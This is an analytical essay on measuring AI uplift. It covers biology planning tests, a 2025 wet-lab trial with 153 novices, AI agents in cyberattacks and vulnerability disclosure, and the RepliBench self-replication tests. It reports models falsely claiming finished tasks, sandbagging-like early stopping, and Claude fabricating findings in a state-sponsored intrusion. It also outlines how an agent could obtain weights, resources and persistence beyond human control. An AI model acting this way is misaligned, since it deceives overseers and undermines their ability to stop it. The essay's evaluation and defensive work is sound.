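### Whether low scores can rule out risk

Evaluators reply to these objections that everyone who succeeds needs a workable plan. In the chain model, the chance of success therefore cannot be higher than the chance of having such a plan. If people with AI almost never produce one, the overall risk is low, however skilled they are in the lab. A high planning score does not show that they could carry out the plan. Anthropic makes a version of this argument in the Mythos Preview card, where it treats the ability to give the guidance of a typical expert as a necessary condition for helping people with basic technical training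 to make known weapons.

The logic is sound, but it depends on the test accurately measuring how often people can produce a workable plan. If novices are poor at getting useful answers from a model, as they were in the study by Zhang and colleagues, their low scores may not apply to a more skilful attacker. Attackers could also have more than 16 hours, copy a published plan, or correct a bad plan as they work. The argument also requires the plans to be bad in absolute terms. RAND's finding of no significant difference between the groups would not be enough alone, because a small study can miss a real effect. OpenAI noted of its own results that standard significance tests mainly guard against false alarms, but that when the aim is to warn of danger, missing a real one may be much worse.

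By 2025, Anthropic could no longer use low scores in this way for known weapons. Claude Opus 4's results had improved so much that the company could not confidently rule out that the model would help people with basic scientific training, so it added stronger safeguards as a precaution. Anthropic's later *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* goes further, saying that Claude Fable 5, the public version of Mythos 5, could give a malicious actor significant uplift. That is a plausible reading of the planning results, but Anthropic's published tests of Mythos 5 all took place on paper or on a computer. They do not show how much of the advantage would carry over to a laboratory, where the 2025 trial with 153 novices found a much less certain benefit.

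For new weapons, Anthropic still uses poor results to argue that the risk is limited. In September 2026, it concluded that Mythos 5.1 could not replace the few world-leading specialists a well-funded team would otherwise need, mainly because its ideas were weak and its judgment was poor. An outside assessment, *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, agreed that this was probably right, but noted that the conclusion depended on subjective ratings from a small panel, possibly fewer than ten experts, and that Anthropic had reported no independent check. One of the three chemistry experts gave the model 0 out of 4 for uplift, while the other two rated it comparable to a knowledgeable specialist.

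## The 2025 laboratory trial with 153 novices

In the summer of 2025, the research nonprofit Active Site ran the largest trial so far of whether AI helps beginners with physical laboratory work. It recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience. About half could use AI models and the internet, and the rest could use only the internet.

Luca Righetti, one of the trial's two senior authors, explained in an essay for METR (2026) why the trial was run. OpenAI's o3 model was already outscoring 94% of expert virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties, but it was unclear whether a novice could turn such answers into working experiments. Zhang and colleagues later found that models from the same period more than tripled novices' accuracy on tasks done at a computer. The benefit in the laboratory trial was much smaller and may have been zero.

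### How the trial worked

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes a controlled trial that randomly assigned 77 people to use AI and 76 to use only the internet. Most were undergraduates, and about half had a background in biological subjects, but nobody had more than two weeks of hands-on experience with the main techniques. Participants worked alone in a fully equipped laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts, for up to 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks.

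The tasks were harmless stand-ins for parts of the process of making a virus from its genetic sequence. The three core tasks were cell culture, cloning and production, with a warm-up exercise before them and a measurement task after. Participants received a goal for each task but no instructions, and they had to pick their materials from a list that included irrelevant items. They could attempt each task as many times as they liked. Hong and colleagues used low-risk materials and kept the tasks separate, so nobody carried out the whole process.

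People in the AI group could use any model from Anthropic, Google DeepMind or OpenAI, including o3, Gemini 2.5 and Claude Opus 4. The developers' filters for dangerous biology questions were off. GPT-5 came out during the trial and was available for only about the last two weeks.

The researchers blocked AI websites and the AI summaries in search engines for the internet group, to prevent the common problem of a control group using the tool being tested. Four of the group's 76 members later said they had occasionally used AI to study, but excluding them did not change any conclusion. All participants had four hours of training in how to use AI before they were randomly assigned to groups, so the AI group did not start with better training.

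Participants knew which group they were in, but the scientists who judged their work did not. Two couriers collected the samples under code names and put both groups' samples into one set before anyone assessed them.

### What the groups achieved

The main measure, registered in advance, was whether a participant finished all three core tasks. Four of the 77 people with AI did so (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%).

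| Task | AI and internet (77 people) | Internet only (76 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Warm-up | 63 (82%) | 59 (78%) |
| Cell culture | 53 (69%) | 42 (55%) |
| Cloning | 12 (16%) | 14 (18%) |
| Production | 14 (18%) | 9 (12%) |
| Measurement | 8 (10%) | 5 (7%) |
| All three core tasks | 4 (5%) | 5 (7%) |

The clearest difference was in cell culture, where 68.8% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the internet group (p = 0.059). If AI made no difference, a gap at least this large in its favour would occur about 6% of the time, slightly above the usual 5% limit for statistical significance. The AI group also finished this task about six days sooner on average. Among the 128 people who attended nearly every session, the gap was wider, at 80% against 62.5%, and was statistically significant. That comparison is slightly less reliable because it excludes people who dropped out, although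 64 remained in each group.

Few people finished the harder tasks, so Hong and colleagues also combined the results of all five tasks in a statistical model, an analysis they had not planned in advance. They estimated that AI would make a novice 1.42 times as likely to succeed at a typical task of this kind, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. Under the model, the probability that AI helps at all was 85.5%. If a novice had a 20% chance of success without AI, the estimate implies about a 28% chance with it, with an interval from 15% to 52%. This is evidence against a very large effect, but AI could still improve novices' chances by a useful amount.

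The researchers also divided the tasks after the warm-up into 22 steps and counted how many people in each group completed each step. The AI group was ahead at 21 of them, all except the last step of cloning. A summary on the nonprofit's site, Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, reports that the AI group was ahead at 16 of 17 steps, with the same exception.

### How AI could help with most steps but not the final result

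The main result depends on the nine people who finished the core tasks. If two more people in the AI group had finished, that group would have been ahead. The 95% confidence interval for the ratio of the two groups' success rates runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so the main result alone is compatible with AI cutting the success rate to about a quarter or multiplying it by about two and a half. Hong and colleagues had planned for far more finishers, and with so few, the trial could easily miss even a doubling of the success rate.

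AI helped most with cell culture, which more than half of the internet group managed without it. Cloning and production stopped far more people, and the AI group did slightly worse at cloning.

This held down the overall result. Participants had to succeed at cell culture before they could attempt production, so anyone who passed both production and cloning had finished the core sequence. In the AI group, 14 people passed production, but only four of them also passed cloning. In the internet group, nine passed production, and five of them also passed cloning. AI may therefore have helped several more people with production without helping them with cloning. If success at the two tasks were unrelated, about two people in each group would have passed both. The actual numbers were higher, probably because some people were better at laboratory work in general.

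The AI group led at 21 of 22 steps, but the steps within a task depend on each other, so this is weaker evidence than it sounds. If all the steps were independent and AI made no difference, the AI group would lead at 21 or more of them about once in 180,000 trials. But nobody can complete the fourth step of a task without completing the third, so an early lead tends to carry through to later steps. More people in the AI group started the tasks, which could have put the group ahead for several steps even if AI gave no further help. Hong and colleagues modelled how far each person got and estimated an 81% to 96% probability that AI helped, depending on the task. They had also registered one intermediate milestone in advance for each of these four tasks. The AI group led on three and was almost level on production, at 13.0% against 13.2%.

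Hong and colleagues argue that early progress still matters, because someone who gets further is more likely to succeed eventually. This is plausible if the remaining obstacle can be overcome with more time and practice. The argument is less convincing for cloning, where the AI group led at every step except the last, at which it had fewer successes.

### A surprise about tacit knowledge

Scientists usually learn cell culture from a mentor, since it requires clean technique and an eye for whether cells look healthy. It was therefore expected to be a good test of tacit knowledge, but 42 of the 76 people in the internet group learned it without a teacher. They typically needed four attempts, while those who succeeded with AI typically needed three.

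Cloning, which depends more on choices made at a computer beforehand, was much harder than the researchers expected. From pilot work, they had estimated the internet group's success rates at 53% for cell culture and 58.5% for cloning. The cell culture estimate was almost right, but the actual rate for cloning was 18%.

This supports the view of Jia and colleagues that people can pick up basic manual skills without a teacher. It is weaker evidence about weapons work, because participants had a fully equipped laboratory, ready-made materials and a clear test of whether they had succeeded, and even then few could manage the harder tasks.

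### How participants used AI

The AI group sent an average of 23 messages a day, but some people barely used the models, while others exchanged up to 1.4 million tokens, the fragments of words that models read and write. About 40% never uploaded an image, although a photograph might have helped a model identify what had gone wrong.

People who used AI more were not significantly more likely to succeed at cell culture. Hong and colleagues suggest that using AI well may require more skill than the participants had. Struggling participants could also have asked more questions, which would hide a benefit from heavier use. Scores on an abstract reasoning test predicted success better, with a score one standard deviation higher nearly doubling the odds. The raw odds of success were about 1.8 times as high in the AI group as in the internet group, which is roughly the same difference, though the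 estimate for AI is less certain.

Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single AI model. The comparison is slightly biased against AI because its users' answers could be split among several models. Still, it makes sense that novices would rather watch someone handle cells than read a description of it.

Between the second and eighth weeks, participants with AI came to think it was helping them less, while those without AI became more convinced that it would have helped. Both groups reported similar effort and frustration, so Hong and colleagues attribute the AI group's loss of confidence to the models' limitations rather than the difficulty of the tasks. These opinions are a poor measure of how much AI helped, because neither group could see how it would have done under the other condition, and the AI group lost confidence in AI during a trial in which it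 did better at cell culture.

AI's advice was more useful for cell culture than for cloning. For cell culture, it gave participants workable step-by-step instructions. For cloning, they needed it to analyse genetic sequences and recommend particular materials, and it often got these wrong. The AI group submitted its first requests for materials sooner than the internet group, but the two groups requested the correct materials at similar rates.

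In the METR essay, Righetti warns that the trial could understate what AI can do because many participants may be slow to learn to use it well, a problem Zhang and colleagues also encountered in on-screen tasks. Participants also could not study outside their sessions. But they did not have to obtain materials or set up a laboratory, and the researchers had simplified the cloning task. These conditions made success easier for both groups, so we cannot infer from them whether the ratio between the groups was too high or too low.

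### The smaller trial at Los Alamos

The ten-person pilot by Romero-Severson and colleagues used a shorter and easier exercise, and its result was more favourable to AI. Three of the five people with AI finished on the first attempt, compared with one of the five in the internet group. Participants who failed could try again, and four of the five with AI had succeeded after two attempts. The paper gives the internet group's total as three of five, but also says that only one person in that group succeeded on a second attempt, which would make the total two. Retries did not widen the gap between the groups under either total.

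Staff at Los Alamos helped people who got stuck, for example by suggesting how to word another question to the model. Active Site's participants had no such help, which may be one reason so few finished. The staff's help also makes the pilot harder to interpret, since some of the success in both groups may have come from it. Romero-Severson and colleagues thought the exercise was too easy to reveal uplift clearly, because people without AI could mostly do it.

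Volunteers in early sessions found a version of ChatGPT with video and audio distracting and used its written instructions instead. The pilot itself used o1, a reasoning model that gave better instructions, but its answers were often so long that reading them slowed people down.

### Failures that began on screen

Active Site's result could mean that AI gave good advice but novices lacked the manual skill to follow it. In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) and colleagues from SecureBio and RAND tested this explanation using the participants' conversations with AI and their laboratory notebooks. They focused on the cloning task, in which participants had to choose the right pieces of DNA from a set, choose a method for joining them, and then join them by hand. Participants needed only a computer to make these choices, so AI should have been especially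 useful for that part of the task.

According to the original records, 60 people in the AI group requested materials, and 56 of them requested the correct ones. Only 12 of those 56 (21%) succeeded, so nearly all the failures seem to have happened during the lab work.

But many of those 56 had requested several pieces, only some of them right, and may not have used the right ones. Rodriguez and colleagues therefore checked the notebooks to see which pieces people had used in their last attempt.

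| Stage of the cloning task | People in the AI group | Share of those at the previous stage |
|---|---|---|
| Started the trial | 77 | |
| Requested materials | 60 | 78% |
| Used the right pieces | 33 | 55% |
| Also used the right method | 29 | 88% |
| Succeeded | 12 | 41% |

Of the 48 people who requested materials and failed, 31 had a plan that could not have worked. Twenty-seven used the wrong pieces, and four used the right pieces with the wrong method. Only 29 people had a workable plan, and 12 of them succeeded. Counting only those 29 raises the apparent success rate at the bench from 21% to 41%.

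Bench work was still a serious obstacle. Of the people who requested materials, 48% ended up with a workable choice of pieces and method, and 41% of those succeeded. Under the chain model, perfect choices could at most have doubled the number of successes, while perfect bench work could have multiplied it by 2.4. Under the original coding, the figures would have been 1.07 and 4.7, so the bottleneck looked almost purely manual. After the recount, choices and bench work were bottlenecks of similar size.

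Rodriguez and colleagues acknowledge that better advice might not have helped the 31, because some or all of them might have failed at the bench anyway. If none had succeeded, the total would have stayed at 12. If they had succeeded at the same rate as the other 29, about 13 more people would have succeeded, raising the AI group's success rate for cloning from 16% to about 32%. The actual rate would probably have been lower, since people who chose correctly may also have been more careful at the bench.

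Using the last attempt could also overstate how many failures happened on screen. Someone might have started with the right pieces, made a mistake at the bench, wrongly blamed the pieces and switched to others. The recount would classify that person as having chosen wrongly, even though their first mistake was at the bench.

Rodriguez and colleagues report the recount only for the AI group. Without the same figures for the internet group, readers cannot tell whether AI led people into bad choices or merely failed to prevent them. The internet group's slightly higher success rate at cloning is consistent with both explanations. Participants could also cause a wrong choice themselves, by leaving out information the model needed or ignoring a correct answer. But the transcripts showed that the models often gave incorrect advice and responded poorly to badly written questions.

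This weakens a common reading of the trial, that AI supplied the knowledge and novices lacked only tacit skill. In the cloning task, choosing the pieces is part of the idea stage, and AI often failed at it. In a study that recorded only the final result, these failures would have looked like failures of execution.

### What newer models might change

Rodriguez and colleagues report that 2026 models no longer make several of the mistakes that mattered in the trial and depend less on well-written questions. They expect that a new trial could find more uplift. The reduced dependence on well-written questions may matter as much as the corrected mistakes, because a novice often does not know which details to include in a question.

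Other evidence suggests that newer models still cannot reliably plan this kind of work from start to finish. *BenchBench-Cloning* (October 2026) tests whether models can write complete cloning plans. The strongest model, GPT-6 Astra, passed 27% of the tasks, and 14 of the 50 remained unsolved after ten attempts at each. Failed plans usually looked complete and well reasoned, and only someone who already understood the experiment would notice the mistakes. The trial's cloning task was simpler, so a model could get it right and still do badly on this benchmark. But a novice with a harder project could lose weeks of lab work to a convincing plan with a hidden error.

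Participants could submit their cloning products for testing and learn within a day that an attempt had failed, though not necessarily why.

Nobody appears to have published a repeat of the trial with 2026 models. In a smaller laboratory test, *ABC-Bench* (2026), a robot did the physical work instead of a novice. A model wrote the robot's instructions for a DNA assembly, and all three runs succeeded. The model's first scripts contained errors in the robot's programming language, but it corrected them once the researchers showed it the error messages. It did better with the real robot than in simulation, possibly because it did not always check its own work in simulation. Three runs of one procedure are limited evidence, and the test did not show whether a novice could have set up the robot. But the runs do show that an AI-written plan can work despite a beginner's lack of manual skill if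 a machine can do the handling.

### How the results compared with forecasts

Before the trial's results were known, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 77 people to predict them. *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, by Parry, Williams and colleagues, reports the median predictions for the share of each trial group that would finish all three core tasks. Superforecasters are people with a record of accurate predictions.

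| Forecasters | Internet only | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| 17 virologists | 30% | 40% |
| 30 superforecasters | 8% | 16% |
| All 77, including 30 biosecurity experts | 12% | 27% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The virologists' forecasts were furthest from the actual percentages, but their two medians imply that AI would make success about 1.3 times as likely, which is close to the pooled estimate of 1.42 for a single task. The superforecasters' medians imply that AI would double the chance of success. The virologists may have misjudged beginners more than AI, although 17 people are too few to be confident about this. Experts who learned their techniques long ago, with teachers and colleagues around them, could easily forget how hard the work is for someone starting alone.

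The forecasters also estimated the chance that people would deliberately or accidentally cause a disease outbreak in 2028 with at least 100,000 deaths or $1 trillion in damage. The median estimate fell from 0.3% to 0.2% after they learned the results. Of the 65 people who answered both surveys, 26 lowered their estimate, 30 kept it and nine raised it. When Parry and colleagues asked them to imagine a later trial in which 25% of people with AI and 5% of people without it succeeded, the median rose to 0.7%. The forecasters evidently thought that novices' laboratory skills affected the risk, but that a fivefold increase in success would not make an outbreak five times as likely.

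The median forecast was that 7% of the AI group would finish the core tasks if the trial were repeated with 2026 models, and 11% if it were repeated in 2030. The forecasts were made before Rodriguez and colleagues showed how many cloning attempts had started from a wrong choice, so 7% may be too low. But better cloning alone could not have raised the 2025 figure above 18%, because only 14 of the 77 people with AI succeeded at production.

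## Finding, exploiting and fixing software flaws

The novices in the 2025 laboratory trial had to do the bench work themselves, however good their AI's advice was. By contrast, an AI agent can in principle carry out every stage of breaking into a computer network, from looking for a weakness to copying the data, because each stage consists of sending instructions to a machine. The remaining bottlenecks are then mostly deciding what to attack, checking the agent's work and, for defenders, fixing what it finds.

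### An espionage campaign run largely by an agent

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes a real operation. In mid-September 2025, the company detected a group using its coding agent, Claude Code, against about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed a handful of break-ins and believes that the Chinese state sponsored the group.

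Anthropic estimates that the agent did 80 to 90% of the tactical work, meaning the technical steps of each intrusion. People chose the targets and decided when to move from surveying a network to attacking it, whether to use stolen login details to go further, and which data to take. In one typical sequence, the agent worked for one to four hours and the human operator for two to ten minutes.

If the work the agent took over would have filled 80 to 90% of an all-human team's time, Amdahl's law limits the speed-up of a single intrusion to between five and ten times. The agent also worked on several targets at once, so the group's total output could have grown by more.

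People made the largest decisions at the idea stage, and the AI agent did most of the execution. The agent also made many smaller decisions, such as which weaknesses to try and which stolen data looked valuable.

Claude often overstated its findings and sometimes made them up, which slowed the operation. It reported login details that did not work and presented public information as important discoveries, so the operators had to check everything it claimed. Anthropic considers such errors an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks.

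The 80 to 90% figure is an estimate from the volume and timing of requests, and Anthropic could see only what the group did with Claude. Any work the group did elsewhere, such as building the software that coordinated the agents, would lower AI's share of the whole project. Anthropic also suggests that less experienced groups could now attempt attacks on this scale, but the campaign is weak evidence for that because this group was professional and well resourced. It shows that AI can save skilled attackers a lot of work, but a novice might not have noticed that the login details were false.

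### Tests of whole attacks

The UK AI Security Institute, formerly the AI Safety Institute, tests whether models can complete an attack without human help. It uses cyber ranges, simulated networks that experts build for practice attacks. In its earlier ranges, the institute gave the model a foothold inside a small network, with no active defenders, no defensive tools and no penalty for setting off alerts.

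| Reported | Range | Model | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2026 | The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview | First model to complete it |
| May 2026 | The Last Ones | Newer version of Mythos Preview | 6 of 10 attempts |
| May 2026 | Cooling Tower | Newer version of Mythos Preview | 3 of 10 attempts |
| December 2026 | Zero Energy | GPT-5.6 Sol | No successful attempts |
| December 2026 | Zero Energy | GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra | Every completed run |

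The newest result comes from the AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026). Zero Energy has stronger security controls than The Last Ones, and its designers did not plant a way in, so the models had to find their own. GPT-6.2 Astra needed just over five hours, according to Geo News' *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026), and the speed of progress surprised the institute.

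These results are hard to reconcile with a general rule that agents fail at long tasks because small errors add up. One likely reason is that a computer usually shows at once whether a step has worked, so an agent can repeat just the failed step instead of starting again. This is the favourable case for retries in the chain model.

The institute switched off the models' safeguards against misuse, so an attacker using the public versions would face an obstacle that the tests left out. The institute also set the goal, so the tests did not measure whether the models could choose a worthwhile target. The models also did not have to obtain money or computers of their own, which an agent would need to copy itself and keep running.

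### What a steady exploited share means

Most publicly known software flaws receive an entry in the Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) catalogue. KIberblick's *100.000 CVEs* (2026) reports that the security company VulnCheck had counted 100,222 entries for 2026 by 13 November. Another tracker, CVE.ICU, had counted 97,664 by the next morning, compared with 48,150 for all of 2025. A VulnCheck researcher attributes most of the growth to people searching for flaws with AI. VulnCheck says the share of flaws that attackers exploit has stayed at about 1.4%.

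If the share of flaws that are exploited stays the same while the total number of flaws doubles, the number of exploited flaws doubles too. At 1.4%, a total of 48,150 flaws gives about 674 exploited flaws, and a total of 100,222 gives about 1,403.

The share has not been steady for long, however. VulnCheck's *State of Exploitation 1H 2026* (2026) compares the number of flaws newly known to be exploited in each half-year with the number published in that half-year. This ratio fell from 2.7% in late 2023 to 1.4% in the first half of 2026. VulnCheck counted 884 newly exploited flaws in 2025, equal to about 1.8% of the number published that year. If the share was really 1.4% in mid-November, the number exploited was about 59% higher than the 2025 total, with six weeks of the year left.

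Reaching even 1,403 newly exploited flaws by mid-November would require a sharp acceleration. VulnCheck recorded 495 in the first half of 2026, only 10% more than in the previous six months, while the number of published flaws rose by 45%. The total would have to grow by about 900 in the next four and a half months.

Google's figures also show exploitation rising. *Vulnerability disclosures are rocketing, but AI is changing the types of flaw* (Woollacott, 2026) reports that Google counted an average of 18 newly exploited flaws a month from January to August 2026, up 71% from 10.5 in 2025. Google's totals are much smaller than VulnCheck's, so the two series cannot be combined, but neither supports the idea that attackers' activity has stayed the same as discoveries have increased.

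### Why attackers use so few flaws

Attackers may lack the time to use more flaws. In that case, the number exploited should stay roughly flat, and the share exploited should fall as the total number of flaws grows. VulnCheck found this pattern for the quickest attacks. In the first half of 2026, about 200 flaws were known to be exploited within 31 days of publication, close to the comparable figures of 196 in 2024 and 194 in 2025. If time is the limit, agents that do most of an attacker's work could allow attackers to exploit more flaws.

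Another possibility is that most flaws are not worth exploiting. Many are in software that few people use or give an intruder little power, and an attacker with one easy way into a product has less use for a second. *Bug count sounds impressive... but means little* (Wilson, 2026) argues that bug counts are misleading for this reason. If a fixed fraction of flaws is worth an attacker's effort, the share exploited should stay steady and the number exploited should grow with the total.

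VulnCheck's data on AI-found flaws fit this explanation. Of 1,061 flaws that researchers attributed to AI-assisted discovery, attackers had exploited 14, or 1.3%, which is close to the rate for all flaws. With only 14 cases, the underlying rate could plausibly be from about 0.7% to 2.2%.

The delay between a flaw's publication and its exploitation complicates both explanations. Among flaws first known to be exploited in the first half of 2026, the median time from publication to the first evidence of exploitation was 80 days, and about 30% had been public for more than a year. When the number of published flaws is growing quickly, this delay lowers the ratio even if new flaws are as dangerous as old ones.

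Suppose attackers exploit 1% of flaws in the half-year they are published and another 1% in the next half-year. If 10,000 flaws are published every half-year, attackers exploit 200 per period, equal to 2% of the number published. If the number published then doubles to 20,000, attackers exploit 200 of the new flaws and 100 of the old ones. The ratio drops to 1.5%, but it returns to 2% in the next period if publication stays at 20,000. VulnCheck warns that it is too early to know whether exploitation will catch up. Some attacks go unnoticed, so the true number of exploited flaws is higher than the known number at any given time.

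Tracking the flaws published in a given period for a year or two would help separate these explanations. If attackers' time is the limit, a larger group of flaws should eventually produce about as many exploited ones as a smaller group, but if value is the limit, it should produce proportionally more. The figures for early 2026 look more like limited time combined with delay, though a true share of 1.4% in November would favour limited value.

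A VulnCheck researcher cited in *Just 1% of AI-Discovered Vulnerabilities Exploited in the Wild* (Poireault, 2026) thought that, by July 2026, AI had helped people find flaws more than exploit them. Code posted online also suggests this. *Death By 20,000 PoCs* (Peterson, 2026) describes how VulnCheck reviews code that people post as working exploits. Fake AI-written exploits have become common for prominent flaws, and the reviewers' most common reason for rejecting a posting is that it contains no exploit code. This is better evidence about amateurs than about skilled attackers, who have little reason to publish code that works.

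### The backlog of fixes

After a defender finds a flaw, someone has to confirm that it is real, report it, write a fix and get users to install it. Anthropic's Project Glasswing, which began in April 2026, gives security researchers and companies access to its Mythos models to search important software for flaws. Anthropic also reports flaws in open-source software to the maintainers.

Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) defines a candidate as any distinct crash or "vulnerability hypothesis" that the AI produces, before anyone has checked it, so candidates are closer to ideas than to results. Anthropic's public dashboard (2026) shows what had happened to them by 2 November.

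| Stage | Number of findings |
|---|---|
| Candidates | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside security firms | 6,376 |
| Confirmed as real | 6,009 |
| Reported to maintainers | 5,087 |
| Acknowledged by maintainers | 3,635 |
| Patched | 629 |

The rows are not a strict sequence, because 3,225 of the reports went to maintainers without the outside review. The firms had reviewed only 17% of the candidates, and maintainers had patched only 12% of the flaws reported to them. Anthropic calls human review the "rate limiting step". Some scientists similarly have hypotheses that they lack the time to test.

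Faster review would move the bottleneck to the maintainers. If 94% of the unreviewed candidates were real, as among those reviewed, there would be almost 30,000 more flaws to report. The true number is probably lower, since Anthropic prioritizes the most serious findings and some candidates are duplicates.

The backlog has grown even though maintainers have patched more flaws. In May, Coopersmith (2026) quoted figures in *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* showing that Anthropic had reported 1,596 flaws and maintainers had patched 97. By November, maintainers had patched 629, raising the patched share from 6% to 12%, but the number of unpatched flaws had risen from 1,499 to 4,458. Part of the gap is because many of the reports are recent. But even if all 629 patches were for flaws reported by May, about three in five of those flaws would still be unpatched.

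VulnCheck counted 217 flaws marked as fixed in Anthropic's public ledger and another 4,866 reported to maintainers, according to Poireault's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026). Anthropic's own count of fixed flaws is 629. KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026) explains that this count is higher because it includes every reported flaw that maintainers have since fixed, whether or not the ledger marks it as fixed. The higher number is the better measure of repairs, and KIberblick notes that VulnCheck sells vulnerability data. On either count, at least 87% of the reported flaws had no fix.

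Some reports also waste maintainers' time. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the data-transfer program curl, received 45 reports from Anthropic. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) covers 34 of them. Stenberg's project rejected 19, confirmed six as low-severity flaws and had yet to assess nine. The 94% confirmation rate applies only to findings that outside firms reviewed, and includes duplicates and flaws that maintainers do not intend to fix. One project's results cannot show how common false reports are, but maintainers have to spend time ruling out each one, just as the espionage group had to check Claude's false claims.

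In October, Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) introduced a scanner that sends findings directly to maintainers who ask for them. This avoids relying on scarce reviewers, but the maintainers then have to check the findings themselves.

Fixing seems to go faster when one organisation controls the process. Anthropic says it has fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its own systems (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Says It Fixed More Than 18,000 Internal Security Issues*, 2026). Those issues may be simpler than flaws in widely used software, so the comparison with the 629 patches is rough. But a company can order its own staff to make a change, while an outsider who finds a flaw has to wait for a maintainer, who may be a volunteer.

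Waiting has also become riskier, because a flaw that one model finds is increasingly likely to be found by another. Anthropic's *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) gives this as the reason for publishing flaws sooner. From January 2027, maintainers will normally have 30 days to fix serious flaws and 45 days to fix others, instead of 90. Anthropic plans to suggest a fix where it can, which should save maintainers some work. They will still have to check that the fix is safe to release, and users will remain exposed until they install it.

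## Tests of whether AI agents can copy and sustain themselves

Autonomous replication means an AI agent setting up copies of itself and keeping them running without human help. A developer can normally stop a misbehaving model by shutting down its servers. If an agent had put copies on computers that nobody knew about, people would have to find and stop every one. In April 2025, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) announced a test of this ability in *RepliBench*, which describes possible harms ranging from an unusually persistent spam bot to costly cyberattacks.

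In science, "replication" also means repeating a study to see whether its result holds up. *ReplicatorBench* (2026) tests how well agents do this with claims from the social and behavioural sciences, so a high score doesn't show that an agent can copy itself.

METR ran pilot tests of autonomous replication in 2023. According to *SOCK* (2025), a later benchmark of self-copying, agents at that time could complete simple operations and outline plausible plans for harder ones, but struggled to carry out long tasks. So even early models could help somewhat with ideas. A plausible outline is weak evidence of a workable plan, though, as the critical errors in the biologists' protocols showed.

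### RepliBench

Black, Cooper Stickland and colleagues (2025) designed *RepliBench* by working backwards from the whole process of an agent copying and sustaining itself to the abilities this would require. They adapted fault tree analysis, which engineers use to trace how a system could fail, and produced 86 tasks, grouped into 20 families across four areas. They tested five models on these tasks.

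| Area | What the agent has to achieve | Results in early 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Getting resources | Money and computing power | Good at renting suitable servers and handling cryptocurrency; some success at persuading simulated people to give money; complete failure at identity checks |
| Obtaining model weights | A copy of the numbers that make up the model | Success against simple security, difficulty with more realistic defences |
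| Copying onto computers | A working copy on another machine | Success at parts of the job, difficulty with the harder tasks |
| Persisting | Copies that keep running and stay out of human control | Difficulty setting up robust, lasting deployments |

The best model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, scored above 50% on 15 of the 20 families, and on nine of the 20 when given only the hardest variants. Models did best where a website or program had a clearly defined interface. The identity checks were versions of the ones banks and payment companies run on new customers. AISI expected later models to do much better at these checks, but thought that until then an agent would need human help to use the ordinary financial system.

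Published descriptions of the benchmark give different sizes. An early institute page about the paper by Black and colleagues gives 201 tasks. Another gives "201 novel task families consisting of 86 individual tasks", but there cannot be more families than tasks. The conference abstract of *RepliBench* gives 20 families and 86 tasks. Most likely, the 1 in "201" was a footnote mark that lost its formatting, and whoever summarised the abstract for the early page took the number at face value. The April announcement gives 65 tasks in its text but 86 in a figure caption, and AISI does not explain the difference.

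### What component tasks can prove

RepliBench consists only of component tasks. If every component is necessary for self-replication, a model that cannot do one of them cannot replicate itself. AISI wants to use this reasoning in safety cases, or structured safety arguments, to argue that a system is safe because it lacks a dangerous ability. AISI does not claim that a model that passes every component task could replicate itself.

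Under the chain model, an agent with a 90% chance of success on each of ten independent steps completes all ten only about 35% of the time (0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.35). An agent could therefore look competent on every step and still fail the whole task about two times out of three.

But an agent that fails at a step can often try again. One extra attempt at each step raises the chance of passing it from 90% to 99%, and the chance of passing all ten to about 90%. Some failures rule out another attempt, though. A company that rejects an applicant's identity documents may refuse to look at a second set, and a clumsy attempt to enter a network may alert its owner. If one of the ten steps allows no second attempt, the chance of passing all ten falls to about 82%.

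RepliBench's headline scores use pass@10, the chance that at least one of ten attempts succeeds. If attempts are independent, a model needs only a 6.7% chance of success per attempt to reach 50% on this measure. The result of 15 families out of 20 therefore shows that the model could sometimes do most kinds of task, but not that it could do them reliably. Pass@10 is the right measure for ruling out a danger, because a model that fails ten times in a row is more likely to lack the ability than one that fails once.

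A failed test rules out the ability to complete the whole process only if the model was trying to succeed. AISI saw models claim to have finished tasks without doing anything, skip parts that seemed ethically dubious, stop early, or refuse to continue after noticing that they were in a simulation. With better elicitation, the same models might have scored higher.

The component also has to be necessary, which depends on the route the agent takes. An agent that rents servers may have to pass an identity check, but one that breaks into other people's computers does not, and neither does one with a human accomplice who opens the account. A model does not have to steal its weights if anyone can download them. AISI limits its claim to the particular breakdown of the process that it used. The 2025 models' complete failure at identity checks was good evidence that they could not support themselves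 as paying customers under a false identity, but much weaker evidence that they could not replicate in any other way.

### Later scores

AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, from December 2025, gives newer results for 11 of the 20 families. The best model from early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time, while two models had exceeded 60% by summer 2025. These rates are averages over ten attempts at each task, a stricter measure than pass@10, so they are not directly comparable with the earlier headline figures.

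An average success rate can also hide the step that matters most. Suppose two models attempt a chain of ten steps. One succeeds 60% of the time at each step, and the other always succeeds at six steps and always fails at the other four. Both average 60%, but the first would complete the chain about 0.6% of the time without retries and far more often with them, while the second would never complete it.

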